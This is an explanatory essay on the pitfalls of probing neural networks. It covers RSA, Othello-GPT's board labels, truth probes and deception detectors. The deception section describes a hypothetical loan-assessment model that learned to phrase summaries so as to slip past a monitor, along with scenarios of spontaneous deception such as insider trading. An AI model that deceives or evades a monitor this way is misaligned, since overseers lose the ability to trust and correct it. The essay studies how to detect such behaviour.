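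A plot of the original network's first two principal components shows two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature is present in smaller components but has no visible effect on the plot, so someone who had only the plot would reasonably conclude that the network did one simple thing. Looking at single units would not help much, because most of them responded to the easy feature, and even the units that carried the hard feature tended to carry more of the easy one.

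### Comparing two systems

The same imbalance affects comparisons between systems, such as a brain and an AI model. Their neurons don't correspond, so researchers often compare their geometries using *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). They show both systems the same stimuli and, within each system, measure the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of stimuli. The RSA score is the correlation between the two lists of distances.

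Lampinen and colleagues found that the networks with the most similar geometries were not the ones that did the most similar things. They used RSA to compare a network that computed both an easy and a hard feature with networks that computed only one. It looked very similar to the networks that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one, although it computed both perfectly. In a further comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs.

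This also undermines a common way of judging models of the brain. Researchers often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, treat the result as the best score any model could achieve, and attribute the remainder to noise. Some of the remainder could come from hard features that the two brains compute in different ways. A model might then reach the supposed maximum without capturing those features.

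RSA scores also depend on the choice of stimuli. In the apple example from the opening section, suppose one brain area encodes only colour and another only ripeness. If every red apple in the experiment is ripe and every green one is unripe, the two lists of distances are identical and the RSA score is 1. If the experiment instead uses one apple of each of the four combinations of colour and ripeness, four of the six pairs differ in colour and four differ in ripeness, but only two differ in both. The RSA score is then −0.5, even though neither brain area has changed.

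In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the misleadingly high score a *mimic effect* and the dependence on stimuli a *modulation effect*. They demonstrated both with two artificial systems. The similarity of two stimuli depended on the straight-line distance between them in a feature space in one system, and on the angle between them in the other. For a set of birds and bicycles, the distances and angles happened to rise and fall together, so the systems' geometries were highly correlated. The distances and angles did not match this way for dogs and aeroplanes, and the correlation was low.

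The researchers also used real recordings from monkey and human cortex, and argued that such confounds are likely in popular sets of images, where categories nest inside broader categories. Animals, for example, differ from vehicles in shape, texture and background, so two systems could easily arrive at similar geometries even if one relied on shape and the other on texture. As with a single neuron, the remedy is to choose stimuli that break the correlation, but the experimenter has to think of the confound first.

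### Computing with encrypted numbers

A linear decoder can still read a variable that takes up little variance. But a system can also compute with variables that a linear decoder cannot read. Lampinen and colleagues show this using *homomorphic encryption*, a way of encrypting data so that a computer can calculate with the data without decrypting them first.

A toy version can be checked by hand. It encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31, because 4³ = 64 leaves a remainder of 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 8 × 31 = 248, which leaves 17. Encrypting the true product, 8, also gives 17, because 8³ = 512 leaves 17. A machine that multiplied 8 by 31 has therefore correctly multiplied 2 by 4, although neither 2 nor 4 appeared in its working. This scheme handles only multiplication and is too small to be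 secure, but full versions can carry out any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

A machine that uses full homomorphic encryption computes in an orderly way, but somebody who studied the geometry of its internal states would find very little order. Brains and neural networks are unlikely to work like this. Such encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar inefficiencies may push learning systems towards formats that are easier to read. The example shows only that researchers have to find out whether a system's geometry is readable, and that they cannot conclude from an unreadable geometry that the system lacks the variable they are looking for.

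The easy feature that dominates the plots is real and does affect the network's output, so an analyst who finds it has learned something true. The researchers found similar biases in other kinds of network, including transformers, the type behind today's language models. However, the details of the network and its training can shift or even reverse these biases. It is not yet known whether brains have the same biases.

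The bias toward large signals is hard to correct. Ignoring variance would give equal weight to every small fluctuation, and most of those are noise. In the network with two outputs, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its outputs. Researchers can confirm that a signal matters by changing it and watching the output, but they usually choose which signals to change with the same methods that favour large ones. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of behaviour. If a network answers two questions correctly and the analyst has found the basis for only one answer, the analysis is incomplete. This check is simple for a network with two outputs but very hard for an animal or a language model, because nobody has fully described their behaviour.

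## Choosing the variable to probe for

The hard feature that was not visible in the plot of principal components was easy to read once someone trained a probe for it. To train a probe, an analyst needs *labels*, which give the variable's value for every input, and the probe learns to predict only those labels. If the labels describe the network's own variables badly, even a well-built probe with plenty of data can mislead.

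### Othello-GPT

The best-known example comes from the board game Othello, in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, but a filled square never becomes empty.

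In *Emergent world representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as F4 or D3, and the network learned to predict a legal next square. It received no description of the board or of how discs turn over. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. A version trained without any game that opens on C5, a quarter of all possible games, had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

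The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error rate was 20.4 per cent for linear probes and 1.7 per cent for a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer. On a network with random weights, the lowest error rates were 26.7 per cent for the linear probe and 25.4 per cent for the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear probe was not simply computing the board from the list of moves. The researchers concluded that Othello-GPT had a nonlinear code for the board.

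After *t* moves the board holds 4 + *t* discs, so over the first 59 moves an average of 34 of the 64 squares, or 53 per cent, are filled. A probe that identified the filled squares correctly but guessed each disc's colour at random would get about 27 per cent of squares wrong. The linear probes of the trained network did only slightly better, with an error rate of 20 per cent, so they recovered very little information about colour.

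### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the labels were the problem. One clue was a neuron that responded on black's turns when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on white's turns when D1 was black and E2 was white. These conditions are opposite in terms of colour, but in both, D1 belongs to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the rules are the same for both, so representing pieces relative to the current player is an efficient way to keep track of the board.

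The researchers relabelled every square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and trained linear probes again. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

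A single square shows why the labels matter. Suppose a black disc sits on D5 while black and then white move elsewhere without flipping it. Its colour stays the same, but it is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. Let *s* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *p* be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's.

| Disc on D5 | Player to move | *s* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
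| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |

The disc is black when *s* and *p* have the same sign and white when they differ, so its colour is the XOR of ownership and whose turn it is. A linear probe cannot read out an XOR of two variables, but a nonlinear probe can effectively multiply *s* by *p* to get the colour, even if the network represents only ownership and the turn.

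Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. In 1,000 test positions, they tried to make it treat one disc as the other player's, and counted how many of its predicted moves were wrong for the altered board. Without intervention, the average was 2.72 errors. Li's method, which adjusts the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matches the new board, reduced this to 0.12. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations reduced it to 0.10.

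Later measurements agree. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.4 to 99.5 per cent for the ownership labels in the last three layers. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested both labellings against a predictor that was given who had placed each disc but never flipped captured discs. The predictor beat the linear probe on colour, by 80 per cent to 74, but lost to it on ownership, by 81 per cent to 99. An analyst with only the colour labels and a linear probe would therefore have had no evidence that Othello-GPT tracks captures, which are the hardest part of the game to follow.

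Li and colleagues measured correctly, and their interventions worked. But "nonlinear" described how the network's activations related to the labels they had chosen, so it depended on the labels as well as the network. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and illustrate it with a network that computes gravity. If one neuron's activation equals the square of the distance between two objects, we could call that a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance. Newton's law uses the squared distance, which is a reason to prefer the second description.

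The episode is also a good argument for assuming that networks use linear codes. Researchers who expected linear codes had a reason to doubt the labels, while those without that expectation could reasonably have stopped at the nonlinear probe. But if researchers blame the labels every time a linear probe fails, no result can count against the assumption. In this case, the new labels also implied that adding a vector would change the moves, which could have turned out to be false.

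### What the better labels leave out

Even the right board labels do not capture everything Othello-GPT represents. Nanda and colleagues found that it also represents which discs were just flipped, and that altering this signal changes its moves. From about the thirtieth move, it often determines the legal moves in a layer before the one where the complete board appears. It may use simpler methods when the board is nearly full, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded, and probes trained only on board labels could not reveal them.

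The labels also treat the squares as unrelated. With three states for each of 64 squares, linear probes give 192 separate directions, and nothing in the method relates D4 to its neighbour D5. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe with one vector for each square and one for each state, which it combines by multiplication. This probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with 57.5 per cent of the linear probe's parameters. The researchers gave it no information about which squares were adjacent, but about 60 per cent of the vectors nearest to a given square's vector belonged to its neighbours. That proportion was much lower when they replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards.

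The probe that Lee and colleagues built found relations between the labels, but the labels still came from people who knew the rules of Othello. The researchers acknowledge that an analyst has to know what structure to look for before building such a probe, and they do not say that Othello-GPT itself multiplies squares by states.

Researchers can avoid board labels by comparing several networks with one another. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that probing may have produced some of the earlier evidence. The researchers trained seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello moves. They then used tools developed to match words across languages to test how well one model's representations could be aligned with another's. They consider the results more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

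A shared layout probably doesn't come from one probe designer's assumptions. However, the models learned from the same kind of data, so they might also agree because certain squares tend to follow one another in play. Alignment also doesn't show what the shared directions represent, since seven networks would align with one another whether they all encoded colour or all encoded ownership.

### True statements and what goes with them

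A short program can label every disc in Othello by colour or by owner, so trying different labels takes little work. Labels for truth are much harder to choose, because the true statements in a collection usually differ from the false ones in other ways too. A probe may learn one of those differences instead of truth, just as a regression made a motor cell seem to encode direction when its activity followed force.

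In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell whether a statement given to a language model was true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then tested probes of this kind on negated statements. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France should reject the claim that Paris is not in France, so a probe for the model's beliefs should reverse its answer when a statement is negated. The probes often did no better than chance on the negations, and sometimes worse. Levinstein and Herrmann suggested that the probes might track something that was only correlated with truth in the training set, such as whether people commonly believe a statement.

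Sometimes the wording of a statement correlates with the variable being probed for. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that language models represent truth along a linear direction, included statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-two" in their data. Such a statement is more likely to be true if its first number is large, so the first number is informative even without the second. Garg found that a classifier that saw only the wording could identify the true statements with 99 per cent accuracy. If a probe of a language model matched that score on the same statements, we would learn almost nothing about whether the model represents truth.

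Testing the probe on statements worded differently from its training data is a better check, and the results vary. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together, the probes judged translations between Spanish and English with 97 per cent accuracy, while Garg's wording classifier did no better than chance. But a probe trained only on "larger than" statements, in a 13-billion-parameter model, scored 7 per cent on "smaller than" statements, where guessing would have scored 50. The probe had probably learned something like "the first number is bigger", which correlates with truth in "larger than" statements and with falsehood in "smaller than" statements. Training on both kinds of statement removed that correlation.

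Another response is to do without truth labels. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed such a method in 2022, called contrast-consistent search. It turns each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and trains a probe to give probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ that make this loss as small as possible:

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The loss penalises a probe if its two probabilities do not add to 1, or if neither is close to 0. A probe that detects truth should avoid both penalties. But a probe can also avoid them by detecting any property *h* of the question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions an animal. If *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h*, the loss is (*h* − *h*)² + 0 = 0, the lowest possible, even if *h* has nothing to do with truth.

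Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in 2023 and showed that the problem occurs in practice. They randomly added either "banana" or "shed" to the end of each text, and the method often learned to distinguish those two words instead of the intended answers. Instead of specifying which statements are true, researchers who use the method assume that truth is the most prominent consistent property in the activations.

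### Which examples count as deception

A statement can be false without being a lie, so labelling it as deceptive also requires judging what the model believes and intends. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained linear probes on a language model that they had instructed to be either honest or deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes that they then tested these probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as one involving insider trading. The best probe caught at least 95 per cent of the deceptive responses, at a threshold that raised false alarms on 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

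*Position* (2026) tested the same probes on a harder comparison than ordinary conversations, using prompts that produce falsehoods without any intention to deceive. These prompts asked the model to be sarcastic, give wrong answers as a game, translate a deceptive line, or speak as a medieval peasant. The probes often produced many false alarms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes similar problems with fiction and role-play, and suggests that such probes may detect a broader difference, such as the one between creative and factual writing.

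Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have the labelled examples needed to test a detector. They want to detect *strategic* deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A poker player who bluffs does this, but an opossum that plays dead is probably following an instinct. Both mislead an observer, so behaviour alone does not show whether an example should be labelled as strategic deception.

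Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. It might have planned to mislead the monitor or acquired a reflex for choosing harsher words. To find out which, they recommend changing the situation, including what the model believes about it, and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. That requires evidence about the model's beliefs, and a prompt written to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

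Role-play causes the most direct conflict over labels. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to adopt personas such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 responses, some in character and some as an ordinary assistant. They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so they label the physician's errors as lies. *Position* labels a medieval peasant's errors as honest. A probe that flags medieval medical claims as lies is therefore correct under the first paper's labels but incorrect under the second's, and improving the probe cannot resolve the disagreement.

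Each definition suits a different purpose. Von Klinski and colleagues want to protect users, who receive the same misinformation whatever the model's reason. Someone who wants to know whether a model is scheming against its developers would do better with a definition that excludes harmless acting. Problems arise when a researcher develops a probe under one definition and someone else relies on it under the other.

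von Klinski and colleagues also tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training examples, so the comparison is largely between sets of labels. The researchers built three tests in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it. In one, the model has to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)", which is true but in the wrong brackets, with "[11]", which is false but obeys the instruction. In another, earlier examples make the false answer more likely than the true one. The last concerns a character who privately believes something false.

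All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on data that included correct answers that broke an instruction, passed all three. This is good evidence that better-chosen examples help, but the researchers had to identify obedience as a confounder before they could separate it from truth.

### Measuring what the list leaves out

A conventional probe predicts labels from a network's activations, so it cannot measure how much of the activity those labels fail to describe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead use an *encoding probe*, which predicts the activations from many properties at once, as encoding models do in neuroscience. The variance these properties leave unexplained is 1 − *R*². Removing one property and refitting the probe shows how much that property contributes beyond the others.

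In the speech model wav2vec2, a conventional probe identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. The two tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of possible answers, so the higher score does not show that the speaker matters more. The encoding probe measured both on the same scale, and speech sounds accounted for more of the model's activity than the speaker's identity did.

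The two kinds of probe gave the most different results after further training. In a version trained to transcribe speech, a conventional probe could still identify speakers from the top layers, but speaker identity explained very little of the activity there. The reverse happened in a version trained to identify speakers. Shen and colleagues also used the method to separate grammar from vocabulary, since a probe can often predict a word's grammatical category from the word alone. Removing the grammatical properties left more variance unexplained even when the probe still had information about the words, so vocabulary did not account for all of the grammar.

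An encoding probe might have exposed the labelling problem in Othello-GPT. Suppose a researcher had used linear regression to predict *s*, the ownership of the disc on D5, from the disc's colour and whose turn it was. Ownership is the XOR of those two variables, so the regression would have explained none of its variance if the four rows of the earlier table are equally common. The researcher could have inferred that something was missing from the list of variables, but not that it was ownership.

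The remainder therefore estimates how much was omitted but doesn't identify what. It also includes noise and any nonlinear effects of the listed properties. Something important may be missing even when the remainder is small, because a property that explains little variance may still control the network's output, as the hard feature did in Lampinen's experiments. Shen and colleagues warn that their results depend on which properties they included and how they represented them, and that a set of properties with more dimensions may appear to contribute more.

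### Chess concepts without human names

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself without seeing any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues probed it for human chess concepts, such as the value of each side's pieces and the safety of its king. Many of the concepts came from the scoring formula of a conventional chess program. Many became decodable as AlphaZero trained, although nobody had taught them to it. But every variable on the list already had a human name, so the probes could find only what AlphaZero had in common with human players. Some researchers have also tried to find variables that no human would have listed.

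In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues, including McGrath, published a way to find candidate concepts in AlphaZero without anyone having to name them first. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring several possible continuations. For each of a set of positions, the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a direction in activation space along which the preferred one scored higher. They favoured directions with few non-zero weights.

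They then discarded most of the candidates, keeping only concepts that were both teachable and novel. They counted a concept as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from example positions and apply it to new ones, and as novel if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct its direction better than activations from human games could. Finally, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and did better on new positions afterwards.

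This method usefully removes the requirement that a concept have a human name. It still assumes that a concept is a direction, and it also assumes that a concept should explain a choice between moves and that another player can learn it from examples. The method would therefore reject a concept that AlphaZero uses but nobody can learn. Four players are too few to rule out that practice alone improved their play, and a grandmaster who finds better moves may have learned a different idea from the one AlphaZero uses.

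### New words and free descriptions

In a 2025 position paper, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people cannot understand AI systems using only the words they already have. They proposed inventing words for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that people want to teach machines. In demonstrations, they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vector that represents it. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made its answers more varied.

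A new word avoids some of the associations of an old one. If researchers call a direction "deception", readers will assume that it covers everything they mean by deception. But somebody still has to choose the examples that give a new word its meaning. In these demonstrations, the examples expressed preferences that people already had about length and variety, so researchers chose the variable by choosing the training examples rather than the label.

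In 2025 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained language models, which they called activation oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. An oracle can answer questions that were not in its training data, so the analyst does not need new labels for every variable. But the analyst still has to think of the questions, and the training data affect what kinds of answer the oracle tends to give.

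The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 do not require researchers to choose a variable in advance. One model writes a description of an activation, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close to the original. The description can therefore mention a variable that researchers had not considered, such as whether Opus 4.6 represented its situation as a possible test.

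However, reconstruction brings back the preference for large signals. If training judges a description by the distance between the original and reconstructed activations, capturing a trivial property that changes the activation a lot helps more than capturing an important one that changes it slightly. The two models might also learn to use a word in a way that helps reconstruction but differs from its usual meaning. Such a description would mislead a reader who takes it literally, even if the reconstruction were excellent.

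The information in a fluent description can also come from the model that writes it. In 2025, Millicent Li, Byron Wallace and colleagues examined several earlier methods for describing activations and found that a system could do well on the usual tests without access to the activations. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model had learned rather than what the model under study had learned. If the describing model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, it may mention France whenever it detects Paris, even if the other model has never learned the connection.

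## Choosing the probe and reading its success

A language model that describes activations in words can add facts that the activations do not contain. An ordinary probe can do the same on a smaller scale, because it is trained on labelled examples and may learn to solve the task itself.

A probe is a function *q* that takes an activation vector *h* and predicts a variable *z*. The analyst chooses which functions to allow, such as all weighted sums followed by a threshold. A training algorithm searches these for the function with the smallest error on examples where *z* is known, and the analyst scores that function on new examples. The score therefore depends on the allowed functions, the labels and the amount of training data, as well as on the network.

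Researchers often move from a high score to the conclusion that the network represents *z* and uses it. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The score reflects the activations, not just what the probe learned by itself.
2. The permitted functions resemble the way the rest of the network reads its activations. For most probes this means weighted sums.
3. The direction that the probe finds is the one along which the network encodes the variable.
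4. If changing the activity along that direction changes the output as predicted, the network uses the variable.

Researchers have found exceptions to all four.

### Did the probe do the work?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check the first premise. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45, from the activations of ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence its own activation vector. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it kept that tag in every sentence. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this *control task*, so a probe has to memorise which tag goes with which word.

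The *control gap* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang call it "selectivity", a word with a different meaning in neuroscience.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Control gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

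All three probes score about equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, a probe of this kind did slightly better with random rules than with real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, hardly changed the accuracy gap between real and arbitrary part-of-speech tags.

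The control gap can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent) than on its first, and barely more accurate than on a version of the model with untrained layers (96.3 per cent). But the second layer had the largest control gap, at 31.4, against 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained version. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of each word is harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on grammar.

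Control labels need to imitate the shortcut the analyst is worried about, which is not always memorising words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising early states. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes beat those trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. The result can be even clearer on artificial tasks, as in *Refit the Probe* (2026), where probes for a parity task scored at least 0.9997 on the real labels and within 0.002 of chance on shuffled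 ones.

A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74 per cent on the control task's random tags, which would make it the least trustworthy of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The random tags depend only on the word, which activations usually encode, so high accuracy on the control task partly reflects the activations. Hewitt and Liang were wrong to assume that only the probe could be responsible.

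### Information that was already in the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise another objection to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table that returns whichever tag a word had in training, so choosing probes for a large control gap favours those that are bad at memorising. They question why memorising should count against a probe, since speakers also have to memorise a great deal about individual words.

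Their main argument concerns what a probe can measure. Let *S* be a sentence, *R* the activations it produces and *T* the grammatical tags. The network computes *R* from *S* alone, and processing cannot add information about *T*, so I(*T*;*R*) ≤ I(*T*;*S*). If no two sentences produce the same activations, somebody with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the activations, so I(*T*;*S*) ≤ I(*T*;*R*). The activations would then contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does.

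The assumption is mild, because two long lists of real numbers are very unlikely to be identical. It would usually hold even for a network with random weights. A perfect, unrestricted probe would therefore find the same amount of grammar in an untrained network, a trained network, and the printed sentence.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that whether the network encodes a property or the probe learned it is a false choice if the aim is to measure information. They recommend using the most accurate probe available, since a probe's errors can only make the estimate of I(*T*;*R*) too low. But by their own argument, that estimate measures a property of language rather than of the network.

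Their experiment used large probes to compare BERT, a language model whose activations depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector wherever it appears. BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they identify both the word and its context. Yet the estimate of this information was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages and slightly lower in the other six, because the probes had too little training data to extract everything that BERT's activations contained.

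BERT and fastText differed in those six languages in how easily a probe could extract the information. Pimentel and colleagues agree that researchers who prefer simple probes probably care about this ease of extraction, and they call for a rigorous definition of it. A probe's success is therefore informative because the probe is restricted. If an unrestricted probe succeeds, the analyst learns almost nothing beyond what a copy of the input would have shown.

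*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one way to measure ease of extraction. Imagine sending the labels to somebody who already has the activations, and counting the bits. In one version of the method, the sender transmits a small first batch in full and trains a probe on it. The probe's predictions then help to compress the next batch, and the sender retrains it after each one. With *K* possible labels and *t*₁ examples in the first batch, the total is

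*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(next batch of labels | activations)

where *pᵢ* is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* batches. A variable in a convenient format costs few bits, because the probe predicts it well after a few examples. Random tags cost many, because the probe has to see each word before it can predict that word's tag. The method doesn't require the careful tuning of probe size that control tasks do. It still measures how easy the variable is for the analyst's probe, which may not be how easy it is for the network.

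### Why weighted sums?

The best argument for linear probes is that transformers rely on weighted sums. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*. Every later component that reads from the stream starts by rescaling it and computing weighted sums of the result. At the end, the model scores each possible next word with one more weighted sum. A variable that a linear probe can read is therefore immediately available to the next component.

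Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, try to turn this into a proof. They consider features that the model communicates through a linear map, and show that each must occupy the same subspace in every context. If *w*·*h* has the same value in two contexts, their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to *w*, so the information that the map extracts lies along *w*. But their definition already requires that a weighted sum can recover the feature, so the theorem describes what follows if features are linearly decodable and gives no reason to think that they are.

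Their experiment is better evidence. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, but replaced its final weighted sum with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe of the same activations reached only about 20 per cent, where chance is about 1 per cent. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A linear readout apparently pushes a network towards a linear format, but a network can also adopt one without it.

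This supports linear probes most strongly near the output, where the final step is a weighted sum. The case is weaker in the middle of a network, where each neuron applies a nonlinear function to its weighted sum. A few such neurons together can compute an XOR, which no single weighted sum can. Attention also multiplies activations together to determine how much weight each earlier word gets, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used this way may not fit their account.

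Some networks use codes that linear probes miss. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks stored each item at a different order of magnitude instead of along a different direction. For example, suppose a single neuron stores the sequence 5, 3 as the number 5.3. A weighted sum can only stretch or shift that number, so no threshold will pick out every sequence whose second item is 3. A probe has to identify the 5 and subtract it before it can read the 3. Larger networks in the same study used linear codes. The colours of discs in Othello-GPT are a more doubtful example of a nonlinear code, because the problem there was the analyst's labels.

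A linear probe can do poorly for reasons other than a nonlinear code. In *Refit the Probe*, when linear probes recovered a variable poorly, nonlinear probes trained on the same labels did no better. In one case the linear probe scored 0.560 and the nonlinear probe 0.525, so the restriction to weighted sums probably didn't cause the poor result.

Linear probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to the format of the code. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, imagine an auditor who tests whether a language model encodes gender. On pairs of sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", her probe makes no errors. On ordinary text, where about seven sentences in ten mention nothing of the kind, it does much worse. They measure performance by the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other.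 If a fraction *α* of the texts carry a marker such as "she", the highest possible AUC in their model is

*α*²Φ(*s*/√2) + 2*α*(1 − *α*)Φ(*s*/(2√2)) + (1 − *α*)²/2

where *s* is the distance between the groups' average activations relative to the spread within each group, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both texts carry a marker, one does, or neither does. When *α* is 0.3 and *s* is very large, the total is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755. No probe could do better, linear or otherwise, however clearly the model encodes gender.

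Hai and Li analyse several causes of failure, of which only curvature is specific to linear probes. If activations lie on a sphere of radius *ρ*, two of them can be up to π*ρ* apart along the surface but at most 2*ρ* apart in a straight line, and a linear probe benefits only from the straight-line distance.

Sample size matters just as much in practice. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, Hai and Li's approximation for the smallest detectable *α* is about 5.1/(*s*√*n*) for *n* test texts. When *s* is 1, an auditor with 100 texts can detect the effect only if about half of them carry a marker. With 10,000 texts, 5 per cent is enough. Hai and Li recommend that an auditor below this threshold report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased. In their tests on six open models, the theory used a single measurement of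 *s* to predict how the AUC would change with *α*.

### Decoder weights and activity patterns

A linear probe's weights can mislead even when its success is genuine. The classic demonstration comes from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, consider two measurement channels. The first picks up the brain signal of interest, *s*, mixed with a distractor *d* such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the distractor:

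*x*₁ = *s* + *d*  and  *x*₂ = *d*

The best decoder subtracts channel *x*₂ from channel *x*₁, since *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*. Its weights, (1, −1), are equally strong on both channels, even though the second contains none of the signal. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place.

To find out where the signal actually appears, Haufe and colleagues convert the decoder's weights *w* into an *activation pattern*, proportional to Σ*w*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. If the signal and the distractor are uncorrelated and have variances *V* and *D*, then

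Σ*w* = ((*V* + *D*) − *D*, *D* − *D*) = (*V*, 0)

The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in the first channel only. In another example, the best decoder gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and the pattern is again (1, 0). The weights and the pattern have the same direction only when the channels are uncorrelated, which is rare in brain data. Researchers still convert weights to patterns. For example, *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* does this for classifiers from four experiments.

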